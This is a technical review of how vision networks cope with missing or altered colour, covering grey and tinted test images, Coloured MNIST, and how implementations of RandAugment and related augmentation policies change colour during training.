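Another pair of edits in the same study comes closer to that comparison. CIELAB and YCbCr, two common ways of storing a picture, keep lightness in one channel and colour in two others. ResNet's accuracy was 72.0% when CIELAB's red–green channel was set to zero, and 39.4% when YCbCr's red-difference channel was set to zero. In CIELAB, zero normally means neutral, so the edit removes a colour contrast without adding a tint. The usual 8-bit version of YCbCr stores neutral as 128, so zero is an extreme value and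 turns the picture cyan. Each edit removes the information in one of the two colour channels, but the one that adds a strong cast lowered accuracy far more. Some of the difference may come from lost detail, because extreme values push many pixels past the limits of 0 and 255.

*Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a tint itself is harmful. Hu and Shi laid a transparent sheet of a single colour over each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and did this for 27 colours, made by setting each channel to 0, 127 or 255. The sheets were all equally transparent and so reduced contrast by the same proportion, which makes a neutral grey sheet a control for a coloured one.

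| Network | Original | Grey sheet | Green sheet | Magenta sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 75.9% | 74.9% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| DenseNet | 82.1% | 80.8% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| VGG19 | 82.5% | 77.7% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| ResNet50 | 85.8% | 81.9% | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| MobileNet | 80.7% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 44.4% |
| AlexNet | 71.6% | 60.6% | 11.6% | 12.1% |

ResNet50 lost 4 points of accuracy under the grey sheet and 37 under the magenta one, so almost all of the loss under magenta comes from the tint rather than the reduced contrast. GoogLeNet was by far the least affected, though it was also among the least accurate on the original images.

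Hu and Shi give different figures for the same ResNet50 in a second comparison, which covers ResNets of different depths. Its accuracy there is 77.3% under the grey sheet and 45.3% under the magenta one. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the difference between grey and magenta is about 32 points in both comparisons. Under the magenta sheet, the 18-layer ResNet fell from 77.9% to 37.5%, a relative accuracy of 0.48, while the 152-layer one fell from 88.9% to 58.9%, a relative accuracy of 0.66. The deeper network also had the smaller colour gap. These results suggest that the deeper network is more robust, although Hu and Shi conclude that depth makes no difference because accuracy falls in proportion.

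Camera errors are much milder than a magenta sheet. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, tested AlexNet and a small network on photographs rendered with wrong in-camera white balance settings. Accuracy was about 6% lower than on the same kind of photographs rendered with the camera's automatic setting. The best results came from correcting the white balance of both training and test pictures, or from training on pictures with realistic white balance errors. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), a longer work that includes this research, argues that existing augmentation methods imitate these errors poorly. Cameras correct white balance before several non-linear processing steps, so strengthening red in the finished picture does not reproduce the error.

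The white balance test used networks that are now very old, so its 6% loss should not be taken as an estimate for current models. The test does suggest that realistic colour casts harm classifiers far less than the artificial tints that produce the largest effects.

### Newer vision and vision-language models

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from the CLIP and DINO v2 families on nine kinds of picture edit, none of which changes hue, saturation or white balance. These general-purpose models turn a picture into a list of numbers, which a classifier or other program can then use. Liu and colleagues measured how far the numbers move when a picture is edited, and found that all six models were generally not robust. Blurring a picture as if through frosted glass, for example, lowered the accuracy of one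 ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. The edits closest to a colour change were those to brightness and contrast, and their results don't show how the models would handle an object with a misleading colour, such as a green tomato.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how changing hue affects vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The test uses 493 pictures with questions whose answers do not depend on colour. It makes nine recoloured versions of each picture by rotating the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the object the question concerns, or in the largest unrelated area. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly on the original and on every recoloured version.

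In the InternVL2.5 family, the score rose from 52.3% for the model with one billion weights to 83.0% for the one with 26 billion. Prompting models to reason in steps also improved robustness. The scores do not measure how much harm the recolouring did, because a model also loses the point if it gets the original wrong. The rule is also severe, since a model that got each of the ten versions right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 82%. Comparing accuracy on the originals with average accuracy on the recoloured versions would give a colour gap like those above. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the scores do not reflect the current state of the art.

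Liang and colleagues found that converting pictures to grey sometimes raised accuracy. This happened with questions about colour illusions and camouflaged objects, where the colours of the unedited picture are misleading.

Conversely, a model's expectations about an object may influence the colour it reports. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on pictures that go against common sense. On its object-colour task, most models scored around 30%. The paper attributes this to expectations about an object's usual colour, or to models attaching a colour to the wrong object, rather than to a failure to perceive colour. A low score alone cannot distinguish among these explanations.

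### Objects that match their background

Colour also helps to separate an object from its background. In *ColorSense*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022) labelled the main colour of the object and of the background in all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using seven named colours and "others". They sorted the pictures into three groups. In "Hard" pictures, such as a green frog on a green leaf, the object and background have the same colour. In "Easy" pictures, the two colours have high contrast under a standard for readable web pages, such as white on blue. "Medium" pictures fall in between.

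Every family of networks did worst on the Hard pictures and best on the Easy ones. The average difference between the best and worst groups was 3.1 points for ResNets and 2.2 points for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Larger models had no clear advantage, and longer training with heavier augmentation reduced the difference by only about 0.6 points on average.

It is doubtful that much of this is about hue. The web standard's contrast ratio compares only how light two colours are. Black on white, which involves no hue, has the highest possible ratio, 21, while red on green has a ratio of 2.9 and counts only as Medium. It is therefore unsurprising that the difference between the groups persisted, though smaller, when Chiu and colleagues converted the pictures to grey. They also found the difference when they compared pictures of similar average brightness, but such pictures can still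 vary widely in the contrast between an object and its background.

As with domain gaps, the groups contain different photographs, so the Hard pictures may be harder for other reasons. For example, an animal that matches its surroundings may also be small or half hidden. The reduction in grey is better evidence that hue plays some part, because it was measured on the same photographs.

For 49 categories of land vehicle, the differences were larger, at 6.6 points for ResNets and 6.9 for vision transformers. Chiu and colleagues see a danger for self-driving cars. However, the estimate is based on few pictures. If the 2,450 vehicle photographs divide between the groups as the whole dataset does, only about 450 are Hard. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error for a group that size is about 2 points, and testing many networks on the same photographs does not reduce it.

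### Coloured MNIST, the limiting case

In natural photographs, it is hard to tell how much an object's colour reveals about its label. Coloured MNIST, an artificial dataset that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, sets this amount exactly. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, but a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. A classifier that recognises every digit perfectly by its shape therefore gets only 75% of the labels right.

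Each digit is also red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. In the test set it matches only 10% of the time, so the colour that indicated one label in training now usually indicates the other. These percentages are for the labels after flipping, which is why colour can predict them better than shape does.

| Rule | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test set |
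|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour alone | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Go by shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With training sets of equal size, the colour rule averages 85% accuracy in training but scores only 10% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Its domain gap is therefore 75 points, while the shape rule has no gap.

In the combined training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. When the two disagree, colour is right about 1.9 times as often as shape. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore follows colour every time, and adding shape does not improve it. Ordinary training optimises accuracy on the training data, so it does not favour shape, which would still work on the test data.

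The same figures show how missing colour differs from wrong colour. A classifier that combines both sets of odds correctly scores 75% on grey test digits, because it has only shape to go on, and 10% on digits with the reversed colours, because it follows colour. A real network might score below 75% on grey digits, because it might never have learned the shapes and because grey digits would be unfamiliar to it. A network that had learned only colour would have to guess, and would score about 50%.

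Removing colour from both the training and the test digits closes the gap. The best possible training accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, while test accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. Whether this improves accuracy in use depends on the pictures the classifier is given. If a share p of them resemble the training data and the rest resemble the test set, the colour rule scores 10% + 75% × p, so it is more accurate than the shape rule only when p is above about 87%.

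## What RandAugment does to the colours of a training image

Randomly recolouring the coloured digits during training would make colour less useful for predicting the labels and push a network to rely more on shape. RandAugment recolours many training images, but it seldom removes colour, and Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues proposed it for a different purpose in *RandAugment* (2019). The strength of its colour changes also depends on which software runs it.

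### The algorithm

The published version of RandAugment has a list of 14 operations, such as rotating a picture or changing its brightness. Each time a picture comes up in training, the program draws one operation at random, with a chance of 1 in 14 for each, and applies it. It then draws again from the full list and applies the new operation to the result, repeating this until it has applied N operations. With N = 2 there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences, some of which use the same operation twice. Over several passes through the training set, the network is therefore trained on many versions of each picture.

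A second number, M, sets the strength of every operation that has an adjustable strength. M nominally ranges from 0 to 10 but can go higher. The user chooses N and M by grid search, training the network with several combinations and keeping the one most accurate on held-out images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues tried three values of N and six of M, and chose N = 2 and M = 9.

RandAugment was a reaction to AutoAugment, in which a separate program learns by trial and error which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. AutoAugment has about 10³² possible policies, too many to test on a large dataset, so the search runs on a small substitute task. For ImageNet, the substitute covered only about a tenth of the categories. Cubuk and colleagues showed that searching on a small task can give the wrong strength. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories,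 the best distortion strength increased with the size of the network and the number of training pictures. RandAugment has only about 100 possible settings, few enough to search on the real task.

With RandAugment, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.3% to 77.6%, the same as with AutoAugment. EfficientNet-B7's rose from 84.0% to 85.0%, compared with 84.4% with AutoAugment. Both the accuracy tests and the grid search use ordinary pictures, and nothing in the procedure favours a setting that makes a network less dependent on colour. Cubuk and colleagues left the effect on robustness as an open question.

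### Operations that move pixels and operations that recolour them

Five of the 14 operations are geometric. They rotate the image, slant it horizontally or vertically, or shift it sideways or up and down. They don't change its colours, except to fill the gaps that open at the edges. Identity does nothing, and the other eight operations change pixel values.

| Operation | What it does | Effect on colour |
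|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Multiplies all values by one factor | Keeps hue and saturation |
| Contrast | Moves all values towards or away from the picture's average grey | Keeps hue, changes saturation |
| Color | Moves each pixel towards or away from its own grey value | Keeps hue, changes saturation |
| Sharpness | Softens or sharpens fine detail | Changes colours mainly near edges |
| Posterize | Rounds each value down to one of a few levels | Makes colours coarser and can shift hue |
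| Solarize | Inverts every value above a threshold | Can change the hue of bright colours completely |
| AutoContrast | Stretches each channel to the full range | Can remove or add a tint |
| Equalize | Spreads each channel's values evenly over the range | Largely cancels the prevailing colour |

Brightness, Contrast and Color treat a pixel's red, green and blue alike, so they preserve its hue unless a value is clipped at 0 or 255. Posterize, Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize work on each channel separately, and all four can change the hue, although none is meant to.

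Solarize can change colours drastically. With a threshold of 178, it turns the orange (255, 128, 0) into the green (0, 128, 0), because it inverts only the red value, which is above the threshold. White becomes black, and a dark brown stays the same.

Equalize comes closest to removing colour. It replaces each value with its rank among the values in that channel, rescaled to run from 0 to 255. Suppose a photograph shows mostly lawn, and a typical grass pixel, (90, 140, 60), has the median value in each channel. All three values become about 128, so typical grass turns mid-grey and green is no longer a reliable cue for grass. The picture still has colours, because a pixel that is unusually red for this photograph ranks higher in red than in green and blue.

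With N = 2, RandAugment applies Equalize, Solarize or both to about 27% of images. Equalize has no strength setting, so it has its full effect even when M is small. In versions where the Color operation is mild, Equalize and Solarize probably disturb colour more than Color does.

### The Color operation

Despite its name, Color changes only how vivid a picture is. For every pixel,

output = grey + f × (image − grey)

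where "grey" is the pixel's value in the grayscale version and f is a factor that depends on M. The function that does this blending in TensorFlow's *official/vision/ops/augment.py* (2024), part of Google's machine-learning library, shows what different factors do. At f = 0 the result is the grayscale picture, and at f = 1 it is the original. A factor between 0 and 1 gives a washed-out mixture. Above 1, the function pushes the values further from grey and cuts them off at 0 and 255.

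The chance that two draws both miss Color is (13/14)² = 169/196, so the program draws Color at least once for 27/196 of the pictures, or about 14%.

The formula for f differs between programs. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* is the version in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Another widely used version belongs to timm, a collection of image models for PyTorch, and Wightman (2019), in *auto_augment.py*, adapted it from the original TensorFlow code. By default it keeps that code's formula:

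f = 0.1 + 1.8 × M/10

At M = 9 this gives 1.72. An option called "inc" replaces the formula with 1 ± 0.9 × M/10, choosing plus or minus at random, which gives 0.19 or 1.81. Torchvision also chooses the sign at random but spreads the same range over 30 steps instead of 10. Its formula is 1 ± 0.9 × M/30, which gives 0.73 or 1.27. The table shows what each version does to a dull red, (180, 100, 100), whose grey value is 124.

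| Version, N = 2 and M = 9 | Operations in list | f | The dull red becomes | Pictures that Color alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TensorFlow code | 16 | 1.72 | (220, 83, 83) | 12.1% |
| torchvision | 14 | 0.73 or 1.27 | (165, 106, 106) or (195, 94, 94) | 13.8% |
| timm, default | 15 | 1.72 | (220, 83, 83) | 6.6% |
| timm with "inc" | 15 | 0.19 or 1.81 | (135, 119, 119) or (225, 81, 81) | 6.6% |

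The share is lower in timm because the program skips each operation it draws with probability 0.5.

At this setting, only timm's "inc" option makes pictures nearly grey through the Color operation, and it does so to about 3.3% of them. Even these keep some colour. The ripe tomato's pure red becomes roughly (110, 62, 62) and the unripe tomato's green becomes roughly (62, 87, 62), so a network could still separate the two by hue, which would be impossible after true grayscale conversion.

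In the original formula, Color has no effect at M = 5, reduces colour below that and exaggerates it above. The recommended range for M in an online copy of the original function, *def distort_image_with_randaugment()*, is 5 to 30, and within that range Color never makes a picture greyer. For the large network EfficientNet-B5, Cubuk and colleagues chose M = 17, where f is 3.16 and most colours become garish. Raising M to make a network rely less on colour would, in this version, show it increasingly vivid pictures.

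NVIDIA's image-processing library includes RandAugment and lets the user choose between two kinds of scale for the magnitude M. On the first, every adjustable operation gets stronger as M rises. On the second, Color, Brightness, Contrast and Sharpness are weakest at middle values of M, while Posterize and Solarize get weaker as M rises.

timm and torchvision also differ in operations other than Color. At M = 9, timm rotates a picture by 27° and torchvision by 9°. Posterize in torchvision drops only the last binary digit of each value, which nobody would notice. timm's version leaves 8 levels per channel by default. With "inc" it leaves 2, which limits the whole picture to at most eight colours. The description "RandAugment, N = 2, M = 9" is therefore not enough to tell which of these versions was used to train a network.

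This also complicates one of the few pieces of evidence on what the colour operations contribute. Cubuk and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of the 14 operations, and averaged the change in accuracy from adding each one. Rotation added 1.3 points and each of the two slants added 0.9. Color, Contrast and Brightness added nothing, while Solarize lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and Posterize by 0.3. Identity, which doesn't change the image, added 0.1, so differences of that size probably mean little.

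The experiment used M = 4, where the original formula gives f = 0.82, a change that is hard to see. If the experiment used that formula, it tested Color at close to its weakest, so the result doesn't show that colour operations are useless for ordinary accuracy. The case for one shared strength is also weaker for colour operations. Cubuk and colleagues found that tuning an operation's strength separately gained less than 0.2 points on average, but they tuned only rotation and sideways shift, which don't affect colour.

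### The published list and the released code

The original RandAugment code differs from the paper in its list of operations as well as its scale. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, a study mainly of random cropping, Chou (2026) compared the paper's list with the code the paper links to. The paper lists 14 operations and the code has 16. The code omits Identity and adds Invert, SolarizeAdd and Cutout, which covers a random square of the image.

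One of the two additions that affect colour, Invert, replaces every value v by 255 − v, as in a photographic negative. This moves every hue to the opposite side of the colour wheel, so red becomes cyan, and also swaps light and dark. RandAugment's published list of operations contains no hue rotation, but the released code effectively does, because it inverts about 12% of pictures when N = 2. Wightman's version also includes Invert, but torchvision's does not.

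SolarizeAdd adds a constant to every value below 128. In Wightman's adaptation the constant is 99 at M = 9, which changes the unripe tomato's green from (0, 130, 0) to (99, 130, 99) and cuts its saturation from 1 to 0.24. So the original code washes out some strong colours through SolarizeAdd, though not through the Color operation.

Chou also found that Contrast in the released code is faulty. It should move values away from the picture's average grey, but the code uses the number of pixels divided by 256 in place of that average. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels the result is 196, a light grey, whatever the picture shows. With f = 1.72, a mid-grey of 128 drops to 79, so the operation mostly darkens the picture. It does little to hue because it treats the three channels alike. Chou corrected the fault before training any models, so their accuracies don't measure its effect. Anyone who reproduces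 the 2019 results from the paper's description alone will still train on somewhat different pictures.

TensorFlow's maintained version has since gained options to skip operations at random, vary the strength and leave out chosen operations. An experimenter could use the last option to remove only the colour operations and measure how much they contribute to robustness.

### Other ways of altering colour in training

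Robustness studies often compare RandAugment with other augmentation policies or combine it with them. The policies differ most in whether they ever include a completely grey image in training.

| Policy | What it does to a training picture | Completely grey pictures | Changes of hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment, published list | Applies N random operations at strength M | No | Only as a side effect |
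| Colour jitter | Randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, sometimes hue | Only if the user lets saturation fall to zero | Yes, if the user includes hue |
| Random grayscale | Converts the picture to grey with a fixed probability | Yes | No |
| AutoAugment, ImageNet policy | Applies one of 25 learned pairs of operations | No | Yes, through Invert |
| AugMix | Averages the original with several altered copies | No | Only as a side effect |
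| 3-Augment | Solarizes, greys or blurs the picture | Yes, a third of them | Only when it solarizes |

Each operation in an AutoAugment pair has its own probability and strength. Three of the 25 pairs for ImageNet contain Invert with probability 0.6, so the policy turns about 7% of pictures into negatives. Two pairs contain Color at strength 0 with probability 0.4, which timm and torchvision again implement differently. In timm, strength 0 means f = 0.1, so about 3% of pictures come out nearly grey. In torchvision, it means f = 1, which leaves the colours unchanged.

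AugMix usually makes three copies of an image, applies one to three random operations to each, and blends them with the original in random proportions. The blending softens every colour change. Wightman marks Color, Contrast, Brightness and Sharpness as absent from the AugMix paper, but timm and torchvision both include them by default. A result reported for AugMix may therefore come from training with or without saturation changes.

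3-Augment, which is part of the 2022 DeiT III recipe for training vision transformers, applies one of three operations to each picture with equal probability. One of the three is greyscale, so a third of the training pictures are fully grey. The recipe of Tian and colleagues greys a fifth. Both recipes produce far more grey pictures than any standard version of RandAugment, so a network trained with either has already been trained on many grey pictures before it is tested on them.

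Wightman's code also has a setting that runs the RandAugment procedure on 3-Augment's operations instead of the usual list. With N = 2 and M = 9, this setting removes 95% of the colour from about 31% of the pictures, although the procedure is still called RandAugment.

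## Does RandAugment narrow the gap on artificially recoloured images?

RandAugment may make a network less sensitive to missing or wrong colours, but the evidence is indirect. None of the seven studies discussed below trained the same network with and without RandAugment and compared the two on grey and hue-rotated pictures. In the closest comparison, between two ResNet-50 networks, the one whose training included RandAugment had the smaller colour gap but was no more accurate on grey pictures.

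### Resemblance between training and test changes

Augmentation helps most against changes that look like the ones it makes. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* illustrates this with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained several networks, each with a single kind of operation, and tested them on pictures with motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on shifted, slanted or rotated pictures did much better than a network trained without augmentation, while those trained on posterized, equalized or solarized pictures did no better. The training method overlaid altered copies of a picture, and overlapping copies that are slightly out of place look like a blur.

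To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only default augmentation. This layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers, h(x). They describe an alteration t by the average change it causes in those numbers:

f(t) = average over pictures of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two alterations are similar if their values of f are close. The "minimal sample distance" between an augmentation policy and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest value of f among 100,000 alterations drawn from the policy.

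Only the nearest alteration counts, so a varied policy can be close to many different corruptions at once. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of blurred pictures and pictures with impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over a picture. Error on noisy test pictures stayed low until almost none of the training pictures were noisy. A few similar examples were therefore enough, which supports counting only the nearest alteration.

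They then took nine common operations, five geometric and four that change colours, and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a subset's distance from the corruption and the network's error on it was above 0.6, so closer subsets usually gave lower error.

If the resemblance between augmentations and test corruptions matters this much, a policy that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark from the corruptions they could find that least resembled those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lowered a ResNet-50's error by 8.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new benchmark. AutoAugment's benefit shrank less, from 3.1 points to 2.0. This is mildly encouraging for RandAugment, which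 shares AutoAugment's broad mix of operations.

One of the new corruptions for CIFAR-10 does involve colour: transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that misaligns the colour channels and leaves coloured fringes around objects. AutoAugment cut the error on these images from 42.9% to 31.8%, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 59.5%. However, they differ greatly from an artificially recoloured image, such as one of a green tomato, because most of the object keeps its true colour.

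### What resemblance predicts for grey and wrong hues

Mintun and colleagues did not test RandAugment, and the corruptions above don't include grayscale conversion or hue rotation. The principle still leads to predictions for both, but these depend on which version of RandAugment was used to train the network.

How much RandAugment helps on grayscale images should depend on how close to grey its greyest training pictures come. The Color operation multiplies a picture's colour by a factor f, so drawing it twice multiplies the colour by f². At M = 9, torchvision's lowest factor is 0.73, and two such draws leave 53% of the colour. In timm with the "inc" option, one draw can leave 19% and two can leave 4%. Only about one picture in 3,600 gets two such draws, but that is some 360 pictures in each pass through ImageNet. Training with "inc" should therefore help more on grey pictures than training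 with torchvision's version. The original TensorFlow code makes colours more vivid at M = 9, so any help from it on grey pictures would have to come from other operations, such as Equalize.

The RandAugment operation closest to hue rotation is Invert, which torchvision's version leaves out. Invert changes hue in the same way as a 180° rotation, and the two edits give identical results for any pixel whose largest and smallest channel values add up to 255. They differ most for white, which Invert turns black and hue rotation leaves unchanged. Training on inverted images should therefore give a network some protection against a 180° hue rotation, and probably less against a 90° one. With torchvision's version, the only protection would come from side effects of other operations, such as Solarize.

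When Mertens and colleagues retrained three networks with random changes of hue and saturation, the networks' predictions became more stable under hue shifts. This is some direct evidence that training on wrong hues helps networks handle them, but the augmentation was designed to change hue, and RandAugment is not.

The predictions also depend on a distance measure that may not handle colour well. Brightness was one of the corruptions for which distance predicted error poorly. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness badly because it is a single low-level property that varies greatly between images. The same could be true of saturation and overall hue.

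### Two ResNet-50 networks compared

Burgert and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks on their 800 photographs. One was trained with only random crops and mirror flips as augmentation. The other was trained with a modern recipe that Wightman, Touvron and Jégou published in 2021, which includes RandAugment at strength 7. The table gives the results under both rules that Burgert and colleagues used to decide whether an answer was correct.

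| Rule for a correct answer | Training | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in grey | Colour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | Plain | 95.4% | 88.1% | 7.3 points |
| | Modern | 93.1% | 88.3% | 4.8 points |
| Top answer | Plain | 96.2% | 90.8% | 5.4 points |
| | Modern | 94.0% | 90.7% | 3.3 points |

Under the 0.5 rule, the modern recipe reduced the colour gap by about a third, but almost entirely because accuracy on colour photographs fell. The network that used the recipe classified about 18 fewer colour photographs correctly than the plain network did, and only about one more grey photograph.

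Accepting the top answer instead of applying the 0.5 rule gives the same pattern, with a smaller gap for the modern network and almost equal accuracy in grey. The 0.5 rule could have been unfair to the modern network because its training recipe includes Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels and tends to make a network less confident even when its answer is right.

A more serious problem is that the photographs probably favour the plain network, because they were mostly chosen for how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them. On the full ImageNet validation set, a plainly trained ResNet-50 scored 74.2%, while the modern recipe reaches 80.4%. The modern network's lower accuracy in colour may therefore result from how the photographs were chosen. On ordinary photographs, it could well be more accurate in both colour and grey.

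Even a clear advantage could not be credited to RandAugment alone, because the modern network also trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 100, with a different optimizer and loss function. Besides Mixup, its recipe includes CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, and stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. Burgert and colleagues also list random erasing and label smoothing, but *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) describes the same recipe without them. Burgert and colleagues had to piece the settings together from papers, code and model descriptions, so some details may be wrong, but both lists include RandAugment at strength 7.

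Training with RandAugment does not guarantee a small colour gap. In the same experiment, ConvMixer and MobileNetV3 both lost more accuracy on grey images than the plain ResNet-50, although Burgert and colleagues list RandAugment in the training recipes for both. These networks differ from the ResNet-50 in design as well as training, so the results don't show that RandAugment widened the gap.

### Training with and without RandAugment

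In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) trained the same networks with and without RandAugment, but tested them on a different kind of shift from artificial recolouring. They made the pictures with an image generator, which turns a long list of random numbers into a picture. The training pictures came from one region of the possible lists, and the test pictures came from regions progressively further away. All the pictures look like ordinary small photographs, and colour is only one of the things that can vary between them.

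On the main example set of images, RandAugment raised every network's accuracy before the shift and slowed the decline as the shift grew. The gap therefore narrowed, and accuracy on the shifted images must also have risen. Accuracy still dropped by around 10% between the training region and the shifted ones.

Another experiment by Friedman and Chowers fits the resemblance principle. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region made almost no difference to how robust a small ResNet was to the shift, but training it on pictures from the generator's whole range made it completely robust. The variety of the pictures made the difference, and Friedman and Chowers suggest that RandAugment works by adding variety.

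*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compared plain training with RandAugment on a wider range of benchmarks. In the table, benchmarks with names ending in "-C" contain corrupted pictures. PACS and OfficeHome test networks on pictures in a style they weren't trained on, such as sketches after training on photographs.

| Benchmark | Measure | Plain training | RandAugment |
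|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Error, lower is better | 30.54% | 19.65% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Error, lower is better | 59.05% | 46.59% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Error, lower is better | 74.58% | 66.95% |
| ImageNet-C | Error, lower is better | 69.37% | 66.88% |
| PACS | Accuracy, higher is better | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| OfficeHome | Accuracy, higher is better | 68.2% | 67.4% |

In these results, RandAugment often improves robustness, though the gain on full-size ImageNet pictures is small. They provide little evidence about colour, because ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions include noise, blur, fog and image compression but no grayscale conversion or hue rotation. Two of the 15, brightness and contrast, are also RandAugment operations, so some of the improvement may come from training on changes much like those in the test.

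Yoo and Yoon explain the improvement in a way that would make resemblance less important. They observe that a small change to a picture has the same effect on a network's output as some small change to the network's weights. Training that keeps the error low on slightly altered pictures should therefore also keep it low when the weights change slightly. Weights with this property are called a flat minimum. Yoo and Yoon then use a mathematical bound on the error on new data, which becomes tighter as the minimum becomes flatter. The bound does not depend on whether the new data resemble the augmented pictures, so by this argument RandAugment could help with wrong hues even though it rarely produces them.

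The measurements partly support the argument. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RandAugment led to flatter minima than plain training by all three measures that Yoo and Yoon used. But it lowered accuracy on OfficeHome, which should not have happened if the benefit applied to every kind of shift. Results on adversarial attacks were also mixed. On CIFAR-10, RandAugment lowered the error from 77.67% to 76.30% under one type of attack and raised it from 98.48% to 99.86% under another. The bound also contains a term for how different the new data are from the training data, so a flat minimum does not guarantee good results after a large shift.

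The corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose for their dissimilarity should be a good way to decide between the two explanations, but the result reported for them doesn't settle the question. Yoo and Yoon report that RandAugment cut the error on the CIFAR-10 version from 8.13% to 3.07%. Mintun and colleagues measured an error of 27.1% there with the same type of network and no extra augmentation, so the two studies evidently did not measure the same thing.

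### The effect of single operations

RandAugment mixes many operations, and some may help with colour shifts while others do nothing or do harm. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested its operations one at a time. For each operation, they trained networks on a random mixture of altered and unaltered pictures, then tested them on pictures with a property missing from the training set.

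In three of their six datasets, that property was colour. The pictures show simple shapes, computer-drawn scenes or a robot arm, and the network has to name a shape. It might train on red and blue hearts and squares, for example, and then be tested on green ones. This is the closest any of the seven studies comes to testing RandAugment's operations on unfamiliar colours.

No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Invert helped on two of the three colour datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, but did harm on MPI3D. The resemblance principle can explain the improvements, since inverting an image introduces new hues, but not the harm. Perhaps swapping light and dark in MPI3D's pictures of a robot arm did more harm than the new hues could offset.

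The Color operation helped on most of the six datasets, including at least two of the three that test colour. It leaves hue unchanged, so it cannot have shown the network the missing hues. More likely, varying the strength of colours makes them a less reliable cue, so the network relies more on shape. If so, RandAugment could give some protection against hue changes without producing them. Color reduced performance on Camelyon17's tissue slides, so it does not help with every kind of image.

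Wiles and colleagues found that RandAugment as a whole gave less consistent results than standard ImageNet augmentation. Colour jitter was essential in their tests on Shapes3D and MPI3D. They conclude that an augmentation works best when it imitates how the data vary, and may otherwise waste some of the network's capacity.

They also reversed the task on dSprites, training networks to classify the colour of shapes and testing them on unseen shapes. Every method, including RandAugment, achieved almost perfect accuracy, so the networks trained with RandAugment could evidently still distinguish hues. The test was easy, though, because there were only a few very different colours. If the colours are red, green and blue, even their negatives (cyan, magenta and yellow) are all distinct.

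In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) compared 39 single augmentations by training a ResNet-50 with each one on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They averaged each network's accuracy over the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021. Darkening the training pictures gave the highest average accuracy, and brightening them ranked 8th out of 40, counting the network trained without augmentation. Both change a picture's lightness but not its hues.

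Two geometric operations in RandAugment, sideways shifts and rotation, also improved accuracy. Average accuracy on the recoloured images was 38.85% without augmentation, 42.79% after training with sideways shifts and 41.70% after training with rotation. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.06% to 92.18% with shifts and 93.75% with rotation. Part of these gains may come from the amount of training, because each augmented training set was twice the size of the original.

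The ranking is a poor guide to which augmentation would help most with missing colour. Only one of the 17 sets compares colour with grey, so an augmentation could make a network much better on grey pictures and barely change its average. Golpayegani and colleagues also trained only one network per augmentation, so small differences, such as the 0.19 points between second and third place, could easily be chance.

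### Training on grey pictures

If resemblance between training and test images is what matters, the surest way to prepare a network for grey images is to include some in its training. This may make the network less accurate on colour images.

Touvron and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy while developing 3-Augment, which turns a third of the training pictures grey. A vision transformer trained with colour jitter alone was 81.4% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Adding grayscale lowered its accuracy to 81.0%. Repeated runs of their standard model varied by only about 0.1 points, so the drop is probably real. Adding blur then raised accuracy to 82.7%, and adding solarizing raised it to 83.1%.

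The more of the training pictures were grey, the smaller a loss of 0.4 points on colour pictures seems. If training used grayscale as its only option and applied it every time, the network never trained in colour, and the loss would be remarkably small.

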